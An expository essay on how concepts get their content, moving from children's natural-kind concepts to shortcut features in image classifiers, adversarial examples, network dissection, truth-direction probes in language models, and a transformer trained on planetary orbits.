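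It also suggests how a child could acquire a new concept. On seeing an unfamiliar animal or hearing a new noun, the child opens a mental file and adds signs to it, beginning with shape. In experiments by Barbara Landau's group, three-year-olds who had learned a made-up name for an object accepted the name for other objects of the same shape 95 per cent of the time, and for objects of a different shape 60 per cent of the time. Children's belief that kinds have hidden natures then governs how they use the file, and which judgements they would take back if they learned that something was a fake.

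The second mechanism is a theory of the kind. A zoologist who knows what makes an animal a skunk can use that knowledge to settle doubtful cases, even without the usual signs. The third is deference, which lets someone who can't tell a skunk from a polecat think about skunks by leaving the decision to people who can tell them apart. For Fodor, the expert is much like an instrument, because the expert's answer connects the animal to the thought.

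One person can have all three. A child might recognise skunks by their stripes, believe that something inside makes them skunks, and ask a parent in difficult cases. Judging by their own answers, the five-year-olds who said that the raccoon had become a skunk seem to have a concept that follows appearances. But if they would accept an adult's correction, their use of "skunk" still depends, through the adult, on what skunks are. Keil's study doesn't settle whether they would, since the interviewer was trying to find out what the children themselves thought.

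### Rupert's best test

Robert Rupert's 1999 "best test" theory does not rely on beliefs about essences. It applies to simple concepts of natural kinds when the thinker has no particular intention about what those concepts refer to. Such a concept refers to the kind whose members have been most efficient at causing it to occur. A kind's efficiency is the number of times its members have caused the concept to occur, divided by the number of times they have affected the thinker at all.

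Suppose a child has thought "skunk" in 18 of 20 encounters with skunks and in 20 of 100 encounters with raccoons, many of them in the dark. Raccoons have caused the thought more often, but their efficiency is 20/100 = 0.2, compared with 18/20 = 0.9 for skunks, so the thought is about skunks. The theory also excludes "skunk in good light" and "skunk or raccoon", because neither is a natural kind.

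Kinds within kinds are harder for the theory to handle. Suppose 10 of the 20 skunks were striped skunks and the child recognised all of them, while the other 10 were spotted skunks and the child recognised 8. Striped skunks then have an efficiency of 1, which is higher than that of skunks in general. Since striped skunks are a natural kind, the theory implies that the child has been thinking about striped skunks all along and was wrong about the spotted ones. It seems odd that being slightly worse at recognising spotted skunks should change which kind the child was thinking about.

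The theory also gives no special role to how people correct themselves. Two children could have the same record of past encounters even if only one would take back "skunk" on hearing about the operation. For Rupert, both would be thinking about the same kind. This is an advantage if we want five-year-olds and adults to share a concept, but it leaves out the self-correction that gives us the most reason to say Keil's older children are thinking about more than appearances.

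### Prinz's detectors

The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that thinking reuses the representations that perception produces. On this view, a concept of skunks is a detector built from perceptual features such as a stripe, a smell and a way of walking.

Prinz has a good answer to the objection that a detector made of appearances can represent only appearances, because he separates what a concept is made of from what it is about. Weiskopf, in *Observational concepts*, explains that Prinz follows Dretske here. A concept represents skunks if skunks can cause it, and can do so because it has the function of detecting them. The features it uses to detect skunks don't have to be part of its content. Similarly, a smoke alarm can have the function of detecting fires even though it senses only smoke.

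Prinz goes further and claims that people can perceive almost anything they have a concept of, including that someone is an uncle. Uncles have no distinctive appearance, but if a speaker asks all the uncles in a room to raise their hands, and everyone is honest, a raised hand will activate a viewer's concept of an uncle. Prinz counts this as perceiving that the person is an uncle.

Weiskopf thinks that this makes the idea of perception too broad. He reserves "observational concepts" for concepts that perception can activate without help from other concepts. They supply evidence about things we can't perceive, and they give us a first way of tracking a category that we later learn to think about in other ways. The example of the uncles supports this division, because a raised hand indicates an uncle only to someone who believes that the uncles are raising their hands. Identifying an uncle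 this way depends mostly on that belief.

The altered raccoon poses the same difficulty for Prinz. It matches the skunk detector perfectly, yet older children say it's a raccoon. Prinz could reply that the story makes them imagine a raccoon on an operating table and reason with that image. But the image has to include the idea that the stripe comes from the doctors and not from what the animal is. It is hard to see which perceptual features could express that. The objection therefore has more force against Prinz's account of what people think with than against his account of what their thoughts are about.

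### Does belief assume what it should explain?

Naturalised semantics is supposed to explain content without assuming any. Yet most of the mechanisms that connect a concept with a hidden kind rely on beliefs. A child who says the animal is still a raccoon may believe it has the same hidden nature as other raccoons. That belief is already about raccoons, so using it to explain why the child's concept is about raccoons seems circular. Ryder made a similar objection to the idea that people simply intend to refer to a kind.

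Laurence and Margolis reply that the connection fixes the content, and the beliefs only help to maintain the connection. Fodor's conditions require only that certain connections exist and depend on each other in a certain way, whatever anyone believes. A child who identifies skunks by stripes and parentage, a zoologist who identifies them by genes and a person who asks the zoologist have very different beliefs, some of which may be false. They have the same concept if all three have thoughts that depend on skunks in the right way.

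This makes the definition no longer circular, and it fits how a child might acquire the concept. The new mental file doesn't need to be about raccoons before the child starts to use it. The tendency to withdraw a label from a fake could, at least in principle, be described as a pattern of causes and effects in the child's head.

The difficulty returns when we ask why that pattern exists. The story about the doctors changes a child's judgement because the child understands words such as "operation", "inside" and "baby". If the child understood those words differently, the story would have a different effect, and the connection with raccoons might not hold. The reply explains the content of one concept by relying on many others, each of which needs its own connection to what it represents.

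That would be acceptable if the chain ended somewhere. Laurence and Margolis mention that some concepts might connect with properties through basic laws of perception, without any beliefs, and the concept of roundness looks like a good candidate. Antony doubts even this step. Fodor says that people learn stereotypes from experience, but he doesn't explain how a round object's effect on the eye becomes a state about roundness. Antony thinks that some natural explanation of content must exist, but that none proposed so far seems to work.

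## Image classifiers and the features they rely on

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "raccoon" or "skunk". It receives only numbers that record the colour of each pixel, so nobody can tell it that a doctor dyed the animal, the way Keil told the children. No single pixel identifies a raccoon. Researchers can inspect every step between the pixels and the label and alter the pictures however they like, which makes it easier to find out what the label depends on.

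### From pixels to a label

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3), because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass this list through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a convolutional network, a type designed for pictures, each unit takes its inputs from a small patch. The network applies the same weights to every patch, so weights that pick out vertical edges do so anywhere in the picture. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones.

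The last layer produces a score z_k for each possible label k, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If "raccoon" scores 3, "skunk" 1 and "cat" 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Training starts with random weights and pictures that people have labelled. A loss function measures how badly the network does on each picture. One common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times.

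This procedure increases the weight of any feature that helps predict the label, regardless of why it does. Suppose a training set contains pictures of 100 melanomas (a type of skin cancer) and 100 harmless moles. The border is irregular in 80 of the melanomas and 20 of the moles, and surgical ink marks the skin beside 60 of the melanomas and 15 of the moles. A simple classifier has one weight for each feature. Both weights start at zero, so the classifier initially gives every picture a melanoma probability p of 0.5. Each picture then changes a feature's weight in proportion to (y − p) × x, where y is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a mole, and x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Summed over the set, the change is proportional to 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30 for the border and 60 × 0.5 − 15 × 0.5 = 22.5 for the ink. Both weights increase, and the formula doesn't take into account why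 ink and melanoma occur together.

If border and ink vary independently within each group, the best classifier for these pictures gives a smooth-bordered spot without ink a melanoma probability of (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.85), or about 11 per cent. With ink, the probability is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15), or 50 per cent. Both figures are correct for the training set, but they become wrong if people start inking moles for some other reason.

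Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the best possible classifier depends only on the probability of each label given the picture. There is good evidence that networks come close to it when new pictures resemble the training pictures, but the features they use include causes, effects and coincidences alike. For example, one network distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, a kind of feature researchers call a shortcut.

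### Ink beside the mole

The ink example is based on a real case. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how gentian violet, an ink surgeons use to mark the skin, affects a network that diagnoses melanoma from magnified photographs. They chose a network already approved as a medical device in Europe and used three sets of images, each showing 130 pigmented growths.

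Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that ink markings on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores, so it classified more harmless moles as cancer. Its specificity, the proportion of harmless moles it correctly identified, fell significantly. This is likely because doctors mark the moles that worry them, which would make ink a useful sign of melanoma in the training pictures. The approval process had evidently not ruled out this kind of mistake.

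How much harm a shortcut does depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a later network that sorted melanomas by whether they had begun to invade deeper tissue. The paper cites the earlier finding but reports keeping pictures with markings in its data. Every growth in the set was a melanoma, so ink couldn't make the network mistake a harmless mole for cancer. Ink could still have been a shortcut for identifying invasive melanomas if doctors were more likely to outline thick ones, a risk the paper acknowledges.

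### Texture or shape?

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify objects mainly by texture, while people classify them mainly by shape. To separate the two cues, they used a program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. In this dissociation test, a network that answered "clock" was following the texture.

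Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the pictures and the procedure favoured this result. The textures also included colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so more of each picture matched the texture's label. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

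Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category from a list. A picture might appear unaltered, in greyscale, smoothed by a filter that removes fine texture but keeps edges, or cut into a grid and shuffled. The grid had 9 pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or 36 to disrupt local shapes too. The networks classified the same pictures.

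ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when the filter reduced texture. It kept 83 per cent with 9 shuffled pieces but only 28 per cent with 36, while people kept 76 per cent with 36. Much of this gap came from the training method, since a ResNet50 trained by more modern methods kept 62 per cent.

The low score with 36 pieces is good evidence against the texture claim, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact and a network that recognised objects by fine texture should have scored well. The comparison between features is less secure. By the experimenters' measures, this type of filter left about half of the texture in a picture, whereas shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. The network may therefore have done better on filtered pictures partly because they lost less texture than the shuffled ones lost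 shape. Removing one feature can also make it seem unimportant when the network can use another instead, just as someone who both smells the milk and reads the date can manage with only one of these checks.

The two experiments also measure different things. Geirhos's group tested which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, while Burgert and colleagues tested which cue a network can do without. A network could follow texture in a conflict and still need local shape to classify ordinary photographs. But it is no longer safe to say that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, because reliance on features in the later experiments varied with the training method and the subject matter. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

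### Patterns too faint to notice

Some of the features that networks use are invisible to people. In a famous example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern of noise, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with greater confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

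A simplified case shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose a label's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values. If we change every value by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × Σ|w_i|, where w_i is the weight on value i. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary picture file, the score rises by about 5.9. If the score for "cat" in the earlier example rose by this much and the other scores stayed the same, the probability of "cat" would rise from 4 per cent to 94 per cent.

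Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that these attacks exploit patterns that do predict the label. They altered pictures imperceptibly so that a network misclassified them, labeled each altered picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on them. To a person, the new training set looked mislabeled. Yet the new network did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the faint patterns must have carried useful information. Ilyas's group called these patterns non-robust features, meaning they are predictive but easy to destroy.

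Freiesleben accepts this conclusion and gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which may predict sweaters well even though people don't use it. The American philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes patterns that belong to the objects pictured from artefacts, which could come from the photography or image processing. The distinction matters because ordinary test pictures usually come from the same sources as the training pictures, so a pattern left by one make of camera could help a classifier on the test but be useless on pictures from elsewhere.

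### What makes it a stop-sign detector?

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. Its developers trained it on a pile of stop sign photographs and a pile of other photographs. A very complicated structure in the pixel values, which Cappelen and Dever call S, makes the light blink. Training shows that most pictures in the first pile have S and most in the second don't, but not that the next photograph of a stop sign will have S, because many different structures could separate the same two piles. Two networks trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights often disagree about some new pictures, so they can't be responding to exactly the same structure.

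A few pieces of coloured tape on a stop sign may keep the light from blinking. Calling this a mistake assumes that the network's response was about stop signs. If it was about S, the response was correct.

Cappelen and Dever argue against the view that we can avoid questions about content by treating the network's output simply as evidence that a stop sign is present. This view works only if the network detects stop signs reliably, and they doubt that training gives us reason to think it does. They do not claim that the network represents only S. On their own view, networks can have content, which depends on outside factors such as the system's history and not on its internal calculations.

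The argument about reliability is too pessimistic about ordinary cases. Developers usually test a network on labelled pictures kept out of training, and success on those is evidence that S goes with stop signs in similar photographs. It is poor evidence about signs with tape on them. A network that relies on S may still detect stop signs. This is the distality problem again, since a frog also responds to a fly through some pattern in its retinal cells.

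During training, the loss function compares the network's output with labels that people supplied. If those people always mistook a certain red advertisement for a stop sign, training would reward the same mistake. The network's function might then be to predict what those people would say. An appeal to function therefore may not show that the network represents stop signs, even though its weights survived training because they helped to separate stop signs from other things.

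In Cappelen and Dever's main example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit learns to give people credit scores by matching the scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. A score of 550 could mean that someone is a poor credit risk, or that an assessor would have thought so. The bank wants to know the risk, but training rewarded agreement with the assessors.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

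Opening up the network might seem to settle whether it uses stop signs or some strange structure, but researchers need to know what would count as finding a concept inside. Freiesleben proposes two conditions. A part U of a network represents a concept C if:

1. U becomes active when the network receives instances of C (co-activation), and
2. removing or changing U takes away or changes the work that C does in the network's predictions (functional role).

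Some evidence suggests that networks learn concepts that people also use. Engineers often adapt a network trained for one task to another with very little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only coincidences in the first set of pictures. Researchers also compare a network's activity for pictures with and without some property, such as redness, and find the direction in which the activity differs. Moving the activity in that direction shows whether the property affects the label. One network relied on red to identify fire engines, and another associated aprons with women. This method can confuse properties, though. If basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, the direction meant to represent basketballs may represent orange instead.

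Freiesleben finds much less evidence that single units represent single concepts. The best-known case for that view comes from network dissection, a method David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They used pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, colours and materials. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activity was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the outlines. The score was the area the marked and outlined regions shared, divided by the total area they covered together, so a perfect match scored 1.

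Bau's group counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored more than 0.04. If the two regions are the same size, that score means only about 8 per cent of each lies inside the other. Even the best examples they displayed scored no more than about 0.3. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the affected category by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case. Freiesleben concludes that most of these units fail his second condition and often barely meet the first.

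Some of this criticism is too harsh, because the scoring method keeps scores low. A unit's marked places cover only about half a per cent of the area of the pictures. If aeroplanes covered 2 per cent, a unit whose marked places all fell on aeroplanes would score only 0.5/2 = 0.25. The small effect of removing one unit also doesn't show that the network has no representation of aeroplanes, since the other 36 could make up for it. Removing all 37 together would be a better test. Freiesleben expects that this would still do little damage, but the figures for single units don't establish it.

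Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a unit that is active wherever people have outlined a plane may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, because the same part of the picture fits both descriptions. Higher scores would not remove this difficulty. Network dissection also can't find a concept that the people who made the outlines didn't include. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial pictures. Experimenters could use such pictures to separate planes from other shiny tubes, which would be a dissociation test for a single unit.

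If a network spreads a concept over many units, researchers won't find it by looking in just one. Freiesleben cites experiments in which networks sometimes became more accurate when training discouraged their units from specialising in particular categories. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, compares networks to highly idealised scientific models. Physicists have modelled flowing liquids with simple rules on a grid, and the overall pattern can match a real flow even though no point on the grid corresponds to a particular bit of liquid. Similarly, a network's input pixels and output labels stand for things in the world, but Duede sees no good evidence that each unit in between does.

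### Buckner's abstraction and Boge's proxies

Buckner thinks that convolutional networks perform a genuine kind of abstraction he calls transformational abstraction. Pictures of a chair from the front and from the side have very different pixel values. The network's layers repeatedly transform the signal until different pictures of chairs produce similar activity. According to Buckner, this gives the network its own representation of a category, and helps explain how people could form general ideas from particular experiences. Such a representation need not be located in a single unit, so Freiesleben's criticism of network dissection doesn't refute his view.

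Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, agrees that networks develop something that plays many of the same roles as concepts but denies that we should call it a concept. He defines a concept as a fairly stable, revisable mental representation that helps to explain what its owner can do. He calls something in a system a functional concept proxy for a set of tasks if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in the set but fails to do so in at least one task outside it.

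Boge's main evidence comes from a 2018 study by Bau's group of a related network, which generates pictures instead of labelling them. When the group switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the network's pictures, so these units helped to produce trees and were not merely active when trees appeared. But other units produced meaningless vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that a network that treats smudges as part of a bedroom, just as it treats beds, has learned which pixels go together and not what a bed is. This goes further than the evidence, because the existence of units that produce smudges doesn't show that the tree units are meaningless.

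Boge's argument from plasticity is more general. People can keep enriching a concept by connecting it with others. A biology student may at first know only that epigenetics sounds like genetics, and later connect it with topics such as diabetes and antibiotics. But a network has a fixed number of units and connections. Boge admits that brains are finite too, so he puts more weight on how networks learn. Training minimises a single loss function, which gives the network a single objective. He thinks that even if the function adds several terms together, training is nothing like a person practising arithmetic and then learning the guitar.

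A single objective can produce more than one ability, though. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it has produced animals that can do many things. Trained networks have also been successfully adapted to new tasks, which suggests that what they learn for one objective can be useful for another. Boge's argument is strongest against a classifier that learns one set of labels and then stops learning. He allows that attributing concepts to future systems that combine several kinds of input could be much more defensible.

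Boge also thinks that proxies could be better than our concepts at some tasks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" is a network that succeeds by using reliable, scientifically important features that no person understands.

Spencer Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated particle collisions that involved a new particle. To test whether it used the particle's mass, they removed that information from the data by weighting each collision by 1/h, where h is the number of collisions with a similar mass. If 400 collisions fell in one range of masses and 100 in another, each range would have a total weight of 1. In one simulation, the network could then only guess. In another, they also had to remove information about the different angles at which electrons and positrons flew off.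 The network had not been given the mass or the angles directly, so it must have extracted that information from the data it received.

But the experimenters could do this only because physicists already had a concept of mass. If the important quantity had been one that nobody had thought of, they would not have known what to remove. Boge's examples all involve quantities that scientists already understood, so they make the Actually Smart Hans plausible but are not actual cases of it.

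### A difference in kind or in degree?

People's concepts also fail outside some range of tasks. Freiesleben mentions a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. What the child has learned works as well as an adult's concept of addition, but only for sums with positive numbers. It therefore seems to meet Boge's definition of a proxy, yet most of us would say the child has the concept of addition but hasn't fully mastered it.

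Boge could answer that the child has a revisable mental representation, which counts as a concept however limited it is. But then the difference between the child and the network depends on whether the representation is revisable or mental, not on failure at some tasks. The definition is also very permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for a person, although the door's designers put the proxy there, whereas networks can develop their own.

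The published definition of a proxy doesn't mention consciousness, but *B1 Progress Report*, a set of slides about Boge's research, adds that a proxy has no connection with conscious representations. That would be a difference in kind. A network that wasn't conscious would then have only proxies even if it never failed at anything, so experiments with tape and shuffled pictures would be irrelevant.

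Boge concedes in a note that some living things may have proxies but not concepts. He thinks there is some case for concepts in insects, but that it would be harder to make for plants. Proxies therefore don't separate machines from organisms. If the case for concepts gradually strengthens from plants to insects to people, it is more natural to think of the difference as one of degree.

Boge's best reason for seeing a deeper difference is the type of mistake that networks make. An invisible change to a picture can make a network give it a completely different label, and Boge compares this to a police officer who fails to recognise a wanted man wearing a little make-up. Buckner replies that the comparison between people and networks is often unfair. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and in some experiments people could guess which wrong label a network would give. Boge seems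 right to object that these experiments used only a selection of adversarial examples and don't explain the rest. But a change that is invisible to people may not be small for the network, just as two flowers that look identical to us may look very different to a bee, which can see ultraviolet light. These mistakes show that networks and people judge similarity differently, which is compatible with both having concepts.

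### Frozen networks and networks in training

A classifier is more flexible if its weights can still change, but developers commonly fix them before anyone uses the network. A network with fixed weights can still respond to combinations of cues, so ink might matter more beside one mole than another. But if ink causes it to misclassify a picture, it will make the same mistake whenever it is given that picture. In this respect it is more rigid than a toad, which can learn to refuse bees. It is a proxy detector, although it uses far more cues than the toad does, and nobody can list them all. A defender of the network can suggest that it tracks melanoma, but a sceptic can always propose some pixel structure that fits the results so far, much as a behaviour rule can explain any success by a chimpanzee.

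During training, the same network can add, drop and reweigh cues. Suppose the developers in the earlier example replace some of their pictures, so that ink appears beside 60 of the 100 moles and 60 of the 100 melanomas. Ink then no longer helps predict melanoma, so training will reduce its weight to zero. The best classifier then gives a smooth-bordered spot a melanoma probability of 20 per cent with or without ink.

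This is flexible tracking, but the network depends on people to correct it. Somebody has to notice the problem with ink, collect the pictures and supply the labels. The older children Keil tested could ignore a false stripe after hearing about the operation once. Training also tends to fix only the problems that developers have thought of. Networks trained on one kind of adversarial example still often fail on pictures altered in another way, such as with simulated snow or fog.

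A classifier uses its output only to select a label, and any further use is up to the people who read it. Some of its internal features have more varied uses. Räz describes a scene-recognition network that developed units for aeroplanes, which helped it identify both airfields and hangars. By Papineau's test, these units represent whatever both uses require. If planes are the only shiny tubes with bars in the pictures, the units could still represent shiny tubes with bars rather than planes. The difference would matter if the same network were trained to distinguish airfields from oil refineries, because refineries are full of shiny pipes.

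## Language models, truth and the laws behind the data

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers, and learns to predict the next token. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" reach it as two short lists of numbers, and nothing in either list marks the sentence as true or false. The model therefore can't detect truth and has to rely on cues such as which words tend to occur together. Researchers have also trained the same type of network on recorded positions of planets. The forces that keep the planets in orbit don't appear in those recordings, so the network can't detect them either.

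Boge's functional concept proxies could occur in language models as easily as in image classifiers. But a language model, unlike an image classifier, can take as input a written explanation that a doctor dyed the raccoon.

### A direction for truth

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer recalculates a list of numbers for every token, using the lists for the tokens before it. The list for a sentence's final full stop can therefore carry information about the whole sentence. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on such lists. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, applied the standard method to several models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. For each statement they took a list h of 4,096 numbers from one of the model's 32 layers, subtracted the average list μ, and calculated

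p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w until statements that people have labelled true get high probabilities and those labelled false get low ones. If we picture each list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, w is a direction in that space, which researchers call a truth direction, and true statements lie further along it than false ones.

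Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but gives the false ones higher scores.

### Early probes and their critics

Collin Burns and colleagues published a method in 2023 that needs no labels. They turned each question into two texts, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe to minimise

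(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second term stops the probe from giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Burns's group also removed the average difference between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the word. Across six models of the time, the probe's answers were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own, which suggested that a model's activity could contain a correct answer missing from its output.

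Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied later that year that features other than truth also meet these requirements. Any yes-or-no feature of a question can do so, such as whether it mentions a banana. If a probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions a banana, and does the reverse whenever it doesn't, both terms are exactly zero. Yet the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct. When Farquhar's group added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, the method often found which word they had added. When the texts included the opinion of a character called Alice, it often found her opinion.

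Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also tested labelled probes, and reported in 2024 that probes which worked on plain statements failed on negated versions of them. They argued that a probe might be tracking what people commonly say or believe. Common belief has much the same structure as truth, since people who believe that Paris is in France don't usually believe that it isn't. This possibility is hard to rule out because researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of, and many other people have written down most of those too.

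### Negation, typos and fiction

Poulis and colleagues found that the failure on negated sentences depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements, so they treated "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. In the middle layers, the same type of probe began to work on both kinds of statement.

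One way to get this pattern is to register whether the city and the country go together and ignore the "not". Suppose an early layer has two numbers for each statement. The first is 3 if the city and country go together and −3 if they don't, and the second is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. For statements without "not", the two numbers always have the same sign, so a probe with weights of 3 and 1 classifies them all correctly. But the true statement that Paris is not in Australia has the numbers −3 and 1, so its score is 3 × (−3) + 1 × 1 = −8 and the probe classifies it as false. If a later layer swaps the sizes, making the numbers −1 and 3, a probe with weights of 1 and 3 gives the same statement a score of 1 × (−1) + 3 × 3 = 8 and classifies it as true.

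The measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses for negated sentences accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and a direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences accounted for about 10 per cent. The two shares were about equal by layer 12, and the second was larger in later layers.

Truth directions appeared only in later layers for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for statements that required counting several cities in a list. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall facts.

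Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether odd wording affects the information itself. They used ten models from four families, all from 2024 or 2025. They added typos to true and false statements, changed the word order to resemble that of Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the result was to a model, they used its perplexity:

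PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(u_i | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives to each token u_i. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If it gives every token 1/100, the perplexity is 100.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered set, so a low score couldn't simply mean that a probe trained on ordinary sentences had failed to transfer. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on the simplest statements in their original wording, and the scores fell as perplexity rose. Scores also fell for the other model families and on harder questions, even when they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. Some of the fall isn't surprising, since a typo in a city's name can remove information that any reader would need. A comparison with people reading the same garbled sentences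 would show how much of the fall is specific to the models.

One of their sets, TruthfulQA, bears on Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about common belief, because its questions invite popular misconceptions and the answers people often give are false. Probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.75 on the original wording of every set, including this one. The model's activity therefore seems to contain more than a record of popular belief, although a probe trained on some of these questions might have learned what a misconception typically sounds like.

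Critics have also asked whether there is one truth direction or many. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that probes transfer between similar tasks but not between very different ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a general direction might exist even if training on one task fails to find it. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from late 2024, on definitional, empirical, logical and ethical truths, and on truths within works of fiction. A probe trained on any one of these kinds of truth worked well on the others.

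The direction also works on fiction, where this set counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true even though Frodo never existed. A direction that classifies this sentence the same way as a fact about boiling water may be tracking what it is correct to say on a given subject rather than what is literally true.

A further test supports this interpretation. The researchers prefaced statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. On this set, a probe that followed literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed the instruction near 1. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence for a general truth direction. But to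 do well on the dishonest set, the probe had to rank true statements below false ones, so it can't have been following literal truth there.

### Planets without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network received the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

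Such accuracy doesn't require forces. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so a predictor can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. Isaac Newton's later theory provides another method, which needs only the last two positions. If r is a planet's position relative to the sun, Δt is the time between observations and GM measures the strength of the sun's pull, then approximately

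r_next = 2r_now − r_before − GM × Δt² × r_now / |r_now|³.

With GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step. At constant velocity, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the exact position on a circular orbit to three decimal places.

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on new tasks to find out whether it relied on anything like Newton's quantities. They reasoned that a system that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from a few examples in a Newtonian way. They first gave it 100 small tasks in which the right answer depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet in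 our solar system, giving it 1 per cent of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly.

Finally, they trained the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is now the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

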